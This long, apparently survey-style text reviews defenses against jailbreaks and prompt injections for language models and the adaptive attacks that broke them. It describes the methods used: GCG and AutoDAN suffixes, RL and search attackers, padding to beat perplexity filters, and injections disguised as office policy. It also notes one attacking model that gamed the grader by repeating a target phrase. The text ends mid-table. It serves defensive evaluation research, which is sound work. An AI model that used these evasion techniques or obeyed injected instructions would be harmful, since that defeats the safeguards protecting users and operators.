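In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues combined the two kinds of change in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their defense randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of the seven rewriting operations from semantic smoothing. The target model answers each repaired copy. If at least half of the answers are refusals, the defense returns one of those refusals. Otherwise it answers the original prompt, which protects honest users from the effects of the rewriting.

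The repair step addresses a weakness in SmoothLLM. Randomly damaged text is rare in training data, and Li, Wu and Liu found that broken words can make models less likely to refuse. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repairing a prompt might also restore the attack, but they argue that it won't, because the disruption affects a few words while the rewriting is based on the whole prompt. This is plausible for a damaged suffix, but a rewriter that works from the whole prompt could also preserve an attack that relies on a persuasive story.

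Their theorem applies to any defense that votes in this way. To hold with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that a single altered copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

A 95% guarantee requires an α of at least 0.89 with ten copies, or 0.62 with 100. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but it is quite loose for small N. At α = 0.8 with ten copies, it guarantees 83.5%, while the exact calculation gives 99.4%. If α is below one half, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of copies.

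To advise how much of a prompt to change, they assume that α rises at least at a fixed rate as the defense changes more of the prompt. They call that rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, not a minimum. The guarantee therefore still depends on attacks becoming less effective as the prompt changes, much as SmoothLLM's depended on fragile suffixes. An attacker breaks that assumption by writing an argument that still works after the rewriting.

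Lin and colleagues tested the defense against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer automated attack that writes readable prompts. They report that the defense is safer and more useful than earlier ones and performs well against adaptive attacks. Their theorem can't confirm this for a new attack until someone measures how often the model refuses a single altered copy of the attack.

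## Models and detectors trained on known attacks

A designer who can't predict what an attack will look like can train a model on examples of attacks. The model can catch rewordings that a fixed rule would miss. In *Rapid Response*, a trained classifier detected unseen variants better than regular expressions did. But the model learns whatever features separate the collected attacks from ordinary text, and a new attack may not share them.

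### Fine-tuning on prompts people had written

The standard way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training. At every training step, an algorithm attacks the current version of the model, and the developer then trains the model to handle those attacks correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for

min_θ mean_x max_a Loss(θ, a(x)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training input and a for a change the attacker is allowed to make. The loss is high when the model gives the wrong answer. The attacker chooses a to raise the loss, the developer chooses θ to lower it, and the attacker gets a new turn whenever θ changes.

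In 2023, Jain and colleagues found it impractical to generate new attacks while training a chat model, because GCG took too long to build each one. They instead used a fixed collection of prompts that people had written while red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A model trained only to refuse these prompts soon refused everything, so they made the prompts a fifth of the training data and used ordinary instructions for the rest.

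| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | Complied, no suffix | Complied, GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, instructions only | 48.5% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA-7B, instructions and red-team prompts | 45.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca-7B, further training on the mixture | 47.4% | 89% | 95% |

The training made almost no difference to the attack. However, even the best of these models complied with 89% of plain harmful requests, so it had hardly learned to refuse. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that had learned to refuse human-written attacks would also resist machine-made ones. A harsher version of the training, which also lowered the probability of the harmful answers in the collection, left the models repeating the same few words.

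### RPO, a defensive prompt

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, left the model's parameters alone and optimized a piece of text instead. Their method, RPO, is much like GCG in reverse. It places 20 tokens after the user's message, as part of the system prompt, and searches for the tokens that minimize

L = −log p(refusal | jailbreak prompt and defensive tokens).

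Every 50 steps, RPO's search tried several jailbreaks on each of 25 harmful requests, with the current defensive tokens in place, and kept the jailbreak most likely to work. Between these rounds, it swapped defensive tokens to make a refusal more probable. The jailbreaks came from GCG, PAIR and a collection of handwritten prompts. RPO was closer to adversarial training than Jain and colleagues' experiment because it generated new GCG and PAIR attacks each time, though it never changed the handwritten prompts.

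On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviors, RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B. GCG's rate fell to zero on all six models tested. On Vicuna, the handwritten prompts' success rate fell only from 79% to 70%, even though RPO had been optimized against prompts of this kind. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Vicuna had too little safety training for the defensive tokens to strengthen.

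RPO helped much less on HarmBench, which has more behaviors than the 25 requests and covers areas they did not, such as copyright. It lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 only from 33.8% to 31.2%. PAIR was one of the attacks used in the optimization, so a new kind of attack can't explain the smaller benefit.

Zhou and colleagues also ran PAIR and GCG with the defensive tokens in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. They call RPO resistant to adaptive attacks on this basis, although they tried only the two algorithms they had trained it against.

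Their theoretical guarantee for unseen attacks is doubtful. In the printed formula, the guaranteed benefit grows the more often the new attacker is stronger than the one used in training, which can't be right. They explain the formula more sensibly, saying that the defense should hold against weaker attackers and may get worse against stronger ones.

### Circuit Breakers

Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG, later helped design a defense that does not train on attack prompts. Zou, Phan and colleagues argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024) that nobody can list every attack, but a developer can describe the outputs a model should never produce. Their method changes what happens inside the model when it begins to write such an output.

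At each layer, a language model stores its processing of the text so far as a long vector, called a representation. Let h be the original model's representation of a text and h′ the representation in the model being trained. The training minimizes

c₁ max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ ‖h − h′‖.

The first term pushes the representations of harmful texts away from their original directions, since the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second term keeps the representations of harmless texts where they were. Its weight c₂ starts at zero and grows until it equals c₁. After this training, a model that an attacker has tricked into starting a harmful answer tends to break off or write nonsense.

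For models that already refuse, the harmful examples contain only the answer, because including the user's request would trigger a refusal and the training would then alter the wrong representations.

The paper compares Circuit Breakers with R2D2, a version of Mistral-7B. HarmBench had trained R2D2 against GCG, following the example of image research. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Mistral with refusal training | R2D2, trained against GCG | Mistral with Circuit Breakers |
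|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, prompts made for another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |

GCG succeeded least often against R2D2, but PAIR and TAP still worked against it most of the time. Circuit Breakers did nearly as well against GCG and far better against the others. It lowered scores on ordinary tasks by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic".

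The defense still depends on its training data. When the researchers trained separate versions on six categories of harm, each version's protection depended largely on how closely the test category resembled its own. The designer therefore needs a good collection of harms rather than attacks. The researchers also claimed the improvement only for single-turn conversations.

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker can replace the vectors that represent input tokens with any others, which nobody could do by typing. Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimizer and starting point. When the attacker could also sample 20 answers during each attack and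 needed only one to be harmful, both rates reached 100%.

Schwinn and Geisler say that this form of attack is unrealistic against company-hosted models and that it also completely broke three other models. They treat it as a sanity check, because an attacker with so much freedom should always succeed and a low success rate suggests a weak attack. They thank the original team for sharing its code and models and helping with the evaluation.

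### Small classifiers as detectors

A separate detector is cheaper than retraining a chat model. The designer takes a small language model of the BERT type, which analyzes text rather than writing it, and fine-tunes it on harmless prompts and known attacks. The detector then outputs a score for how likely each new text is to be an attack. Protect AI and Meta both offer such detectors for prompt injection, and Meta's is called PromptGuard. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a security framework that the company runs in production as a final layer of defense.

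Protect AI and Meta published their detectors but not the training data. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) published both for a detector later renamed PIGuard. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 prompt injections. Some formats that attackers often use, such as spreadsheets, were rare in these datasets, so they had a language model write a few hundred more examples in 17 formats.

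Li and Liu found that existing detectors relied heavily on single words. Prompt injections often tell a model to ignore its instructions, and Protect AI's detector flagged a programmer's harmless question about whether to ignore a warning. The detectors had in effect learned a blocklist that nobody could read or edit. To measure this reliance, Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences using 113 words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary text. Each of the four open detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences.

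PIGuard's designers checked their detector for this fault by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They added 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens to the training data, and the detector's accuracy averaged more than 83% across harmless texts, attacks and the 339 difficult sentences. This reduces false positives but gives the detector no examples of unpublished attacks.

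### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the broadest adaptive test of such defenses. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked each of 12 defenses with the methods they thought most likely to succeed. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections.

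All the attackers followed the same loop: they proposed attacks, scored the results, and used the promising attacks to make better ones. They differed in how they produced the attacks.

- The gradient attacker was GCG. Nasr and colleagues used it only on RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It read the method section of the defense's paper, proposed a prompt, saw the answer and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per request, the training made high-scoring prompts more likely.
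- The search attacker kept a varied pool of attack texts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve a few of them, eight new versions at a time. Another model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They watched the target's actions as it worked and could revise their text as often as they liked.

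Automated search and human attackers mostly targeted agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which a tool's output contains the injected instructions. The table shows the automated results. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which was tested with Llama 3.3.

| Defense | How it works | Threat | Attacker | Attack success rate |
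|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimized defensive prompt | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on harmful outputs | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on injections | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on injections | Prompt injection | Search | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Prompt injection | Search | 99% |
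| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | Search | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Trained detector | Prompt injection | Search | 94% |
| Protect AI | Trained detector | Prompt injection | Search | 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | Prompt injection | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Trained detector | Prompt injection | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Prompt injection | Search | 95% |
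| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

The last two defenses rely on a secret. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarize, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON and 95% of the time with one, because it then found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request.

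### Results for the trained models

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injections. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% in their own static test, compared with 35% for ordinary Llama 3.3. Training therefore stopped most of the known attacks, but it lowered the success rate of search attacks only from 100% to 96%, although the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37.

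The RPO result is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because Zhou and colleagues had also run GCG against their defense, for 500 steps, and it had succeeded on at most 1% of requests. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with what they describe as the original GCG method. The target models, test requests and computing budgets may all have differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear from these results. The reinforcement-learning attacker, which succeeded 98% of the time, wrote readable prompts and disguised harmful requests as fiction. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat the three prompt-based defenses and those that worked on undefended models.

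"The Attacker Moves Second" lists Circuit Breakers among the defenses trained on existing attacks and attributes its failure to that training. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful outputs and said they didn't need attack prompts. The defense may have failed instead because its training data covered only some of the ways a model can represent harmful text, and the attacker found others.

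### Results for the detectors

The table compares the detectors on two models. "Tasks completed" is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent finished.

| Detector | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
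| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even AgentDojo's fixed attack, which wasn't adapted to them. PIGuard stopped that attack completely and was the most resistant to search, but the agent finished only about half as many tasks with it as without it, even though PIGuard was designed to avoid false positives. Nasr and colleagues doubt that detectors like PIGuard would keep their modest advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

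Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, such as a company policy that requires an extra step. A detector that is given only the injected text cannot check whether the policy exists or whether the user wants the step. Google's user instruction classifier avoided this problem by comparing the model's action with the user's request.

### People against search

Nasr and colleagues compared people and search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favors people, because hundreds of participants tried independently while search ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and search beat the other two.

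The contest's per-submission success rates are much less useful. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard running. A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted a working attack. The participants also didn't know which defenses might be present, so they adapted to what they saw rather than to a published design.

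### How much the figures show

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The reinforcement-learning attacker made 160 attempts per request. When the search attack succeeded, it needed a median of only 30 queries against Protect AI and 46 against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each new candidate required a large model with its maximum reasoning budget, so the number of queries understates the computation.

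The search attack also received each detector's confidence score and decision after every attempt. An outsider attacking a commercial service would probably see much less. This difference matters most for Model Armor, which is proprietary. The other three detectors can be downloaded, so an attacker who knows or guesses which one a service uses can run it locally and read its scores.

The 12 defenses can't be ranked by these rates, because the tests used different benchmarks, models and attackers. A 100% rate on HarmBench and a 71% rate on AgentDojo measure different things, and Data Sentinel's figure isn't an attack success rate.

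The jailbreak figures also depend on a judge. Against RPO and Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attacker's reward included the output of HarmBench's classifier, so the attacker could have learned to fool the classifier without obtaining anything harmful. Against StruQ, it did find such a shortcut and earned high scores by repeating the target phrase. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all successful attacks by hand for this reason. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six ways of judging jailbreaks differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, but that HarmBench's classifier remained competitive. Judging errors could account for a few percentage points, but probably not for a success rate near 100%.

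### Retests in 2026

*PISmith* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, then tested eight prompt injection defenses against it on 13 datasets. None of the leading defenses both resisted the adaptive attacks and stayed highly useful on harmless inputs, which matches PIGuard's result in AgentDojo.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, using an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets because the developer knows what must not appear, but a jailbreak defense has no comparable list of forbidden answers.

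*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) retested JBShield, a detector that checks the target model's representations and raises an alarm only if it finds signs of both a toxic topic and a jailbreak. Its designers had reported that GCG never succeeded against it. A version of GCG adapted to the detection rule succeeded up to 53.4% of the time by hiding the toxic topic.

The paper also proposes a replacement detector that tracks the model's tendency to refuse across several layers and token positions and flags unusual patterns. It needs no jailbreak examples for calibration. An attacker with full knowledge of this detector succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but it comes from the detector's inventors, and the detector caught every attack in only five of nine standard attack types.

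### Fixed attacks and newly generated ones

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn any shortcut that covers the whole collection, and then the training doesn't push it to learn more. If the developer instead generates new attacks against the current model, those attacks can exploit the shortcut, and the next round of training has to correct it. Nasr and colleagues say that in image research, only training on newly generated attacks gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2's results follow the same pattern, with strong protection against GCG and little against PAIR.

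Generating attacks during training doesn't guarantee a successful defense, though. RPO was trained this way, but both of its attackers still broke it. Its training adjusted only 20 tokens and used only 25 requests and about ten rounds of new attacks. The Data Sentinel detector was also trained against an attacker that adapted to it, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

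Compute limits how strong the training attacks can be. Each GCG suffix takes roughly 256,000 model calls, so new attacks for one batch of 64 requests would take about 16 million, and the developer would have to repeat this as the model changed. A trained attacking model can write new prompts with much less compute, but it may keep repeating one trick, in which case the defender learns to stop only that trick.

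*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) addresses this repetition. Its method, RETA, keeps a dictionary of the strategies the attacker has used, rewards the attacker for finding different ones, and trains the defender on the resulting attacks. In a test with a four-billion-parameter model, training on attacks generated with this reward gave the defender better protection against a separate attack it had not been trained on. The method still needs an attacker that can already find some successful attacks. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), earlier reinforcement-learning attackers find none against frontier models and so receive no reward to learn from.

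## How fast the defenses fell, and why the first tests missed it

Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign about three months after its designers posted it, and Circuit Breakers about sixteen months after it became public. These intervals depend on what counts as evidence against a defense and when someone looked for it, so they don't reliably measure a defense's strength.

### Four kinds of evidence

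A defense may have a limit reported in its own paper, or it may not be designed to stop an attack that people already use. Later, someone may publish a new attack that avoids it or retest it with an attack aimed at it. A targeted retest is the best test of the idea behind a defense, because it shows whether the defense can stop even the family of attacks it was meant for. For a provider, an existing attack outside the defense's scope can matter just as much, since users will choose whatever works.

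The weaknesses of perplexity filters emerged within about seven months. People were already sharing readable jailbreaks when Alon and Kamfonas posted their paper on perplexity filtering on 27 August 2023. By their 7 November revision, they had reported that the plain filter produced false positives and that their classifier failed on human-written jailbreaks. In October, Zhu and colleagues published AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes readable prompts. In March 2024, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan attacked the filter directly in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*.

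The table adds five other defenses. For papers with several versions, "by" marks the latest date the result could have first appeared. Earlier evidence may exist against PromptGuard and MetaSecAlign.

| Defense and date posted | Evidence against it | Date of evidence | Interval | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, 27 August 2023 | Readable jailbreaks written by people | Before the defense | None | Known attack outside its scope |
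| Perplexity filter | Alon and Kamfonas: human-written jailbreaks missed | By 7 November 2023 | 10 weeks at most | Admitted limit |
| Perplexity filter | Zhu and colleagues: AutoDAN | October 2023 | 5 to 9 weeks | New attack |
| Perplexity filter | Kim and colleagues | March 2024 | 6 to 7 months | Targeted retest |
| Paraphrasing, September 2023 | Jain and colleagues: attack on their own paraphraser | September 2023 | None | Admitted limit |
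| Paraphrasing | Kim and colleagues | March 2024 | About 6 months | Targeted retest |
| SmoothLLM, 5 October 2023 | Robey and colleagues: PAIR still succeeds on 47% of requests to Vicuna | By 11 June 2024 | 8 months at most | Known attack outside its scope |
| SmoothLLM | Ji and colleagues: adaptive PAIR and AutoDAN | 2024 | 3 to 15 months | Targeted retest |
| Circuit Breakers, June 2024 | Improvement claimed only for single-turn conversations | June 2024 | None | Admitted limit |
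| Circuit Breakers | Schwinn and Geisler: attack on the input vectors | July 2024 | About 1 month | Targeted retest |
| Circuit Breakers | Nasr and colleagues | October 2025 | About 16 months | Targeted retest |
| PromptGuard, May 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | October 2025 | About 5 months | Targeted retest |
| MetaSecAlign, July 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | October 2025 | About 3 months | Targeted retest |

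SmoothLLM's four inventors were unusually well placed to know its limits because they also helped write the PAIR paper, which appeared the same month. They presented PAIR's lower success rate against SmoothLLM as a bonus, which was partly fair, but a reader who looked only at the GCG results would have overestimated the defense.

### What the intervals measure

Each interval ends when a successful attack is published, so it includes the time before anyone tried to break the defense as well as the time spent developing the attack and writing it up. For several of these defenses, the wait before anyone tried was probably the longest part. The attack that got past the paraphraser in March 2024 needed only one added instruction, so it can't have taken six months to devise.

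The three intervals that end in October 2025 differ only because the designers posted their defenses at different times and one team then tested them all together. The difference doesn't show that Circuit Breakers was five times as strong as MetaSecAlign. Schwinn and Geisler examined Circuit Breakers early and had results within a month.

Breaking a well-known defense with public code and a striking claim also makes a better paper than breaking an obscure one, so an obscure defense may go unbroken for years because nobody has tried to break it. People who use jailbreaks for their own purposes have no reason to publish them. The time between a defense's publication and its first published break is therefore, at best, an upper limit on how long the defense lasted.

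The effort needed to break a defense once someone starts attacking it is a better measure of its strength, and Jain and colleagues had proposed using it. But a defense that takes great effort to break with one search method may take much less with another, as soon happened with the perplexity filter.

### From a failed search to AutoDAN

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues found that GCG could hardly produce a suffix that both read normally and jailbroke the model. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to GCG's search method, which starts with a fixed-length suffix and swaps tokens anywhere in it, so changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does, and weighs readability against the attack's goal at each token. It can favor a word that helps the attack when many would fit, but usually takes the grammatical continuation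 when there is only one.

One filter used Vicuna-13B to measure the perplexity of the suffix alone. Its threshold of 884 rejected 10% of more than 20,000 prompts that people had written for chatbots. The filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 96% to zero, but AutoDAN's stayed at 88% because its suffixes had a perplexity of about 12, compared with a median of 126 for the ordinary prompts. To reduce AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to reject more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

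The same experiment casts doubt on the September result. Zhu and colleagues also ran GCG with a perplexity goal, using the same weight as Jain and colleagues. With the filter on, this attack succeeded on only 21% of requests to Vicuna but on 70% of requests to Guanaco, which complied with 28% of requests without any attack. The attack that had supposedly failed in September therefore worked quite well on one of the two models originally tested. The filters in the two tests rejected similar shares of ordinary prompts, so strictness doesn't explain the difference. But the later filter scored the suffix as a whole, and one that scored it in windows might have caught more attacks.

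### The Purple Problem

When a jailbreak succeeds, it is often unclear whether the developer defined harmful output badly or the defense failed to enforce a good definition. Kim and colleagues separated the two by choosing a rule that nobody could misunderstand. An output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple", capitalized or not, and safe otherwise.

ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions likely to bring up the word, on 17 topics from science to fairy tales, and 285 of them were kept for testing. The models were Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat and Llama-IT, a version of the first Llama trained to follow instructions, each with seven billion parameters. Without a defense, the models avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers (the defense success rate).

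Next they fine-tuned each model on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to prefer the one without. A program had sorted the answers, so the training data contained no labeling errors. On the test questions, all three models now avoided the word every time. When asked what red and blue make, one described a color in between.

The fine-tuning failed against GCG. The researchers optimized a suffix for each model on ten training questions, aiming for an answer that began with the forbidden word. With these suffixes, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A larger training set didn't help.

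### Two ways to test adversarial training

The researchers then trained the models further, adding one of ten GCG suffixes to half of the training questions. They tested the models with ten newly produced suffixes, and the defense success rate was 100% on all three. Since the test suffixes weren't in the training data, this looks like good evidence that the training generalized.

The test used new suffixes, but it was still static, because GCG had optimized them against the models as they were before the extra training. When the researchers ran GCG against the defended models, the defense success rate fell to 8.7% on Llama-IT, zero on Vicuna and 7.7% on Llama-2-Chat.

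The Llama-2-Chat figure needs a qualification, because the model failed only when the researchers left out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. When the search kept that formatting, the model resisted GCG surprisingly well. Someone who runs the model themselves can leave the formatting out, but customers usually can't if the company serving the model adds it for them.

### The input defenses

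Kim and colleagues also put three input defenses in front of the fine-tuned models: paraphrasing by ChatGPT, a perplexity filter, and four example conversations placed before the user's prompt, each showing a refusal to answer a question about purple. The table gives defense success rates, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Defense | GCG suffixes made without regard to the defense | Adaptive attack, Llama-IT | Adaptive attack, Vicuna | Adaptive attack, Llama-2-Chat |
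|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100% on all three | 8.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% on all three | 0.0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| Example refusals | 0.0%, 100% and 1.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The researchers got past the paraphraser, ChatGPT, by telling it in plain English to leave the suffix alone. Jain and colleagues had expected this to be hard without the paraphraser's parameters, but the researchers did it without them. They still needed the target model's parameters to make the suffix.

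To get past the perplexity filter, Kim and colleagues padded the prompt with predictable text, which diluted the suffix until the whole prompt had lower perplexity than nearly all the ordinary questions. A windowed filter would have avoided this dilution. They claim that no classifier based on perplexity and length could have stopped their prompts. That seems too strong, because their padding repeated one passage several times, and a classifier might learn to flag long, extremely predictable prompts, at least until the attacker varied the padding.

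### What one word can and can't show

The Purple Problem is easier for the attacker than a real jailbreak in one important way. The attack succeeds as soon as the model outputs one specific word, even if the rest of the answer is useless, while someone who wants instructions for a crime needs a long and accurate answer. The models were also small, and the fine-tuning was light compared with what a large developer could do.

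The test otherwise favored the defender. The rule was exact, the labels contained no mistakes, and Kim and colleagues did not penalize a defense for making answers worse unless the model had plainly stopped working. A defense that fails this test could still do better against some real attacks, but its designers would need to explain why a vaguer rule should be easier to enforce.

Checking the output does enforce the rule, because a program can search every answer for "purple" and withhold those that contain it, whatever the prompt. This adds some delay, since the system can't show users an answer as the model writes it unless the check runs at the same time.

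The researchers then tried the same approach on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that uses Google's Perspective API to score how toxic a model's text is. Without a filter, the five models tested produced toxic text between 32% and 92% of the time. When the researchers used Perspective's scores to decide which answers to withhold, the rate fell to zero for every model, and the models' scores on a reading-comprehension test did not change. The drop to zero was guaranteed because the same program did both the filtering and the grading. A defense can therefore get a perfect score on such a benchmark without any improvement in how harm is defined.

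The definitions of harm can be poor. As an output filter, HarmBench's classifier withheld 64.3% of a model's answers on the reading-comprehension test, which is unrelated to harm, and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8. The classifier was trained to grade responses to harmful requests, so it may have misclassified unfamiliar material. A user can also exploit any gap between the definition and the harm, for instance by asking for "purple" spelled backwards. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in filters generally.

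### The image-classifier precedent

Researchers working on image classifiers had already seen the same pattern. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined defenses that appear strong only because they deprive the standard attack of a useful gradient. The attack's search stalls, and the defense's inventors mistake this for robustness. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen more defenses.

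Jain and colleagues knew this history when they borrowed their defenses from image research, but they thought the defenses might work better for text because attacking text takes more computation. They mention one image-cleaning method from 2022 that nobody had broken by September 2023, although two later analyses hinted that it was insecure and just took too much computation to attack.

The perplexity filter failed, as the precedent suggested it would, but not in quite the same way. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained on nearly all possible inputs can be good at recognizing abnormal ones, even when an attacker is trying to fool it. This has worked for simple images such as handwritten digits. A language model trained on a vast amount of text may likewise be hard to fool with gibberish. AutoDAN avoided this difficulty by using normal text, which could also jailbreak the target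 model.

Nasr and colleagues observe that image research also taught researchers to test a defense by running code, because algorithms that needed little compute broke image defenses far more reliably than any person could. In most of computer security, people find the attacks and use tools to help. Language models turned out to resemble the rest of computer security, but many researchers kept running the standard algorithm and reporting its failure as a success for the defense. Nasr and colleagues call the resulting tests worse than those of image research a decade earlier. That judgment is harsh on Jain and colleagues and Robey and colleagues, who did at least try to adapt their attacks.

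### Reused attacks

Testing defenses on a shared collection of attacks takes little effort and lets researchers compare them on the same inputs. Nasr and colleagues object that the public collections are small, so a designer who has studied one can easily overfit a defense to it. They found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

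A collection of attacks also reflects the model it was built on. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, measured how much this matters. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model does a routine job, such as reviewing code or summarizing a meeting, while another model tries to make it break a rule. Most scenarios involve prompt injections or leaks of private data rather than jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender.

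The researchers saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed them three times against each model. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model that had originally failed and 12% of the time against the other two. Attacks that worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini, but attacks that worked on Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. A company that tests its model with attacks that worked on other models may therefore get a low success rate mainly because attacks don't transfer well.

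Researchers still reuse the same benchmarks to test new defenses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer systems that control an agent's actions through fixed rules outside the model. Some of their designers report almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign's 2% came from the same benchmark, so a low number there isn't enough to show that a defense works, although a rule outside the model is harder to bypass with a prompt than trained behavior is. Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG and Circuit Breakers, says in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that non-adaptive tests give a false sense of security. He was promoting a public attack contest at the time, but the history of Circuit Breakers supports his claim.

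### Unadapted searches and small budgets

An attack may fail only because it was stopped too soon. Before any defensive training, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps to make Llama-IT say "purple". After fine-tuning, it needed at least 100 tokens and about 500 steps. After adversarial training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, and each step took longer because the prompt was longer. The training had increased the compute needed more than 23-fold, which Jain and colleagues would have considered of some value. But a standard GCG run uses 20 tokens and 500 steps, and a researcher who kept to those settings would probably have declared the model secure.

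The number of rounds matters in the same way when the attacker is a language model. Jain, Hartmann and Li gave each attacker up to 15 rounds. After each attempt, the attacker could read the defender's answer and the score, while the defender started afresh. The table shows the attack success rates from 315 contests per defender.

| Defender | After one round | After up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
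| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
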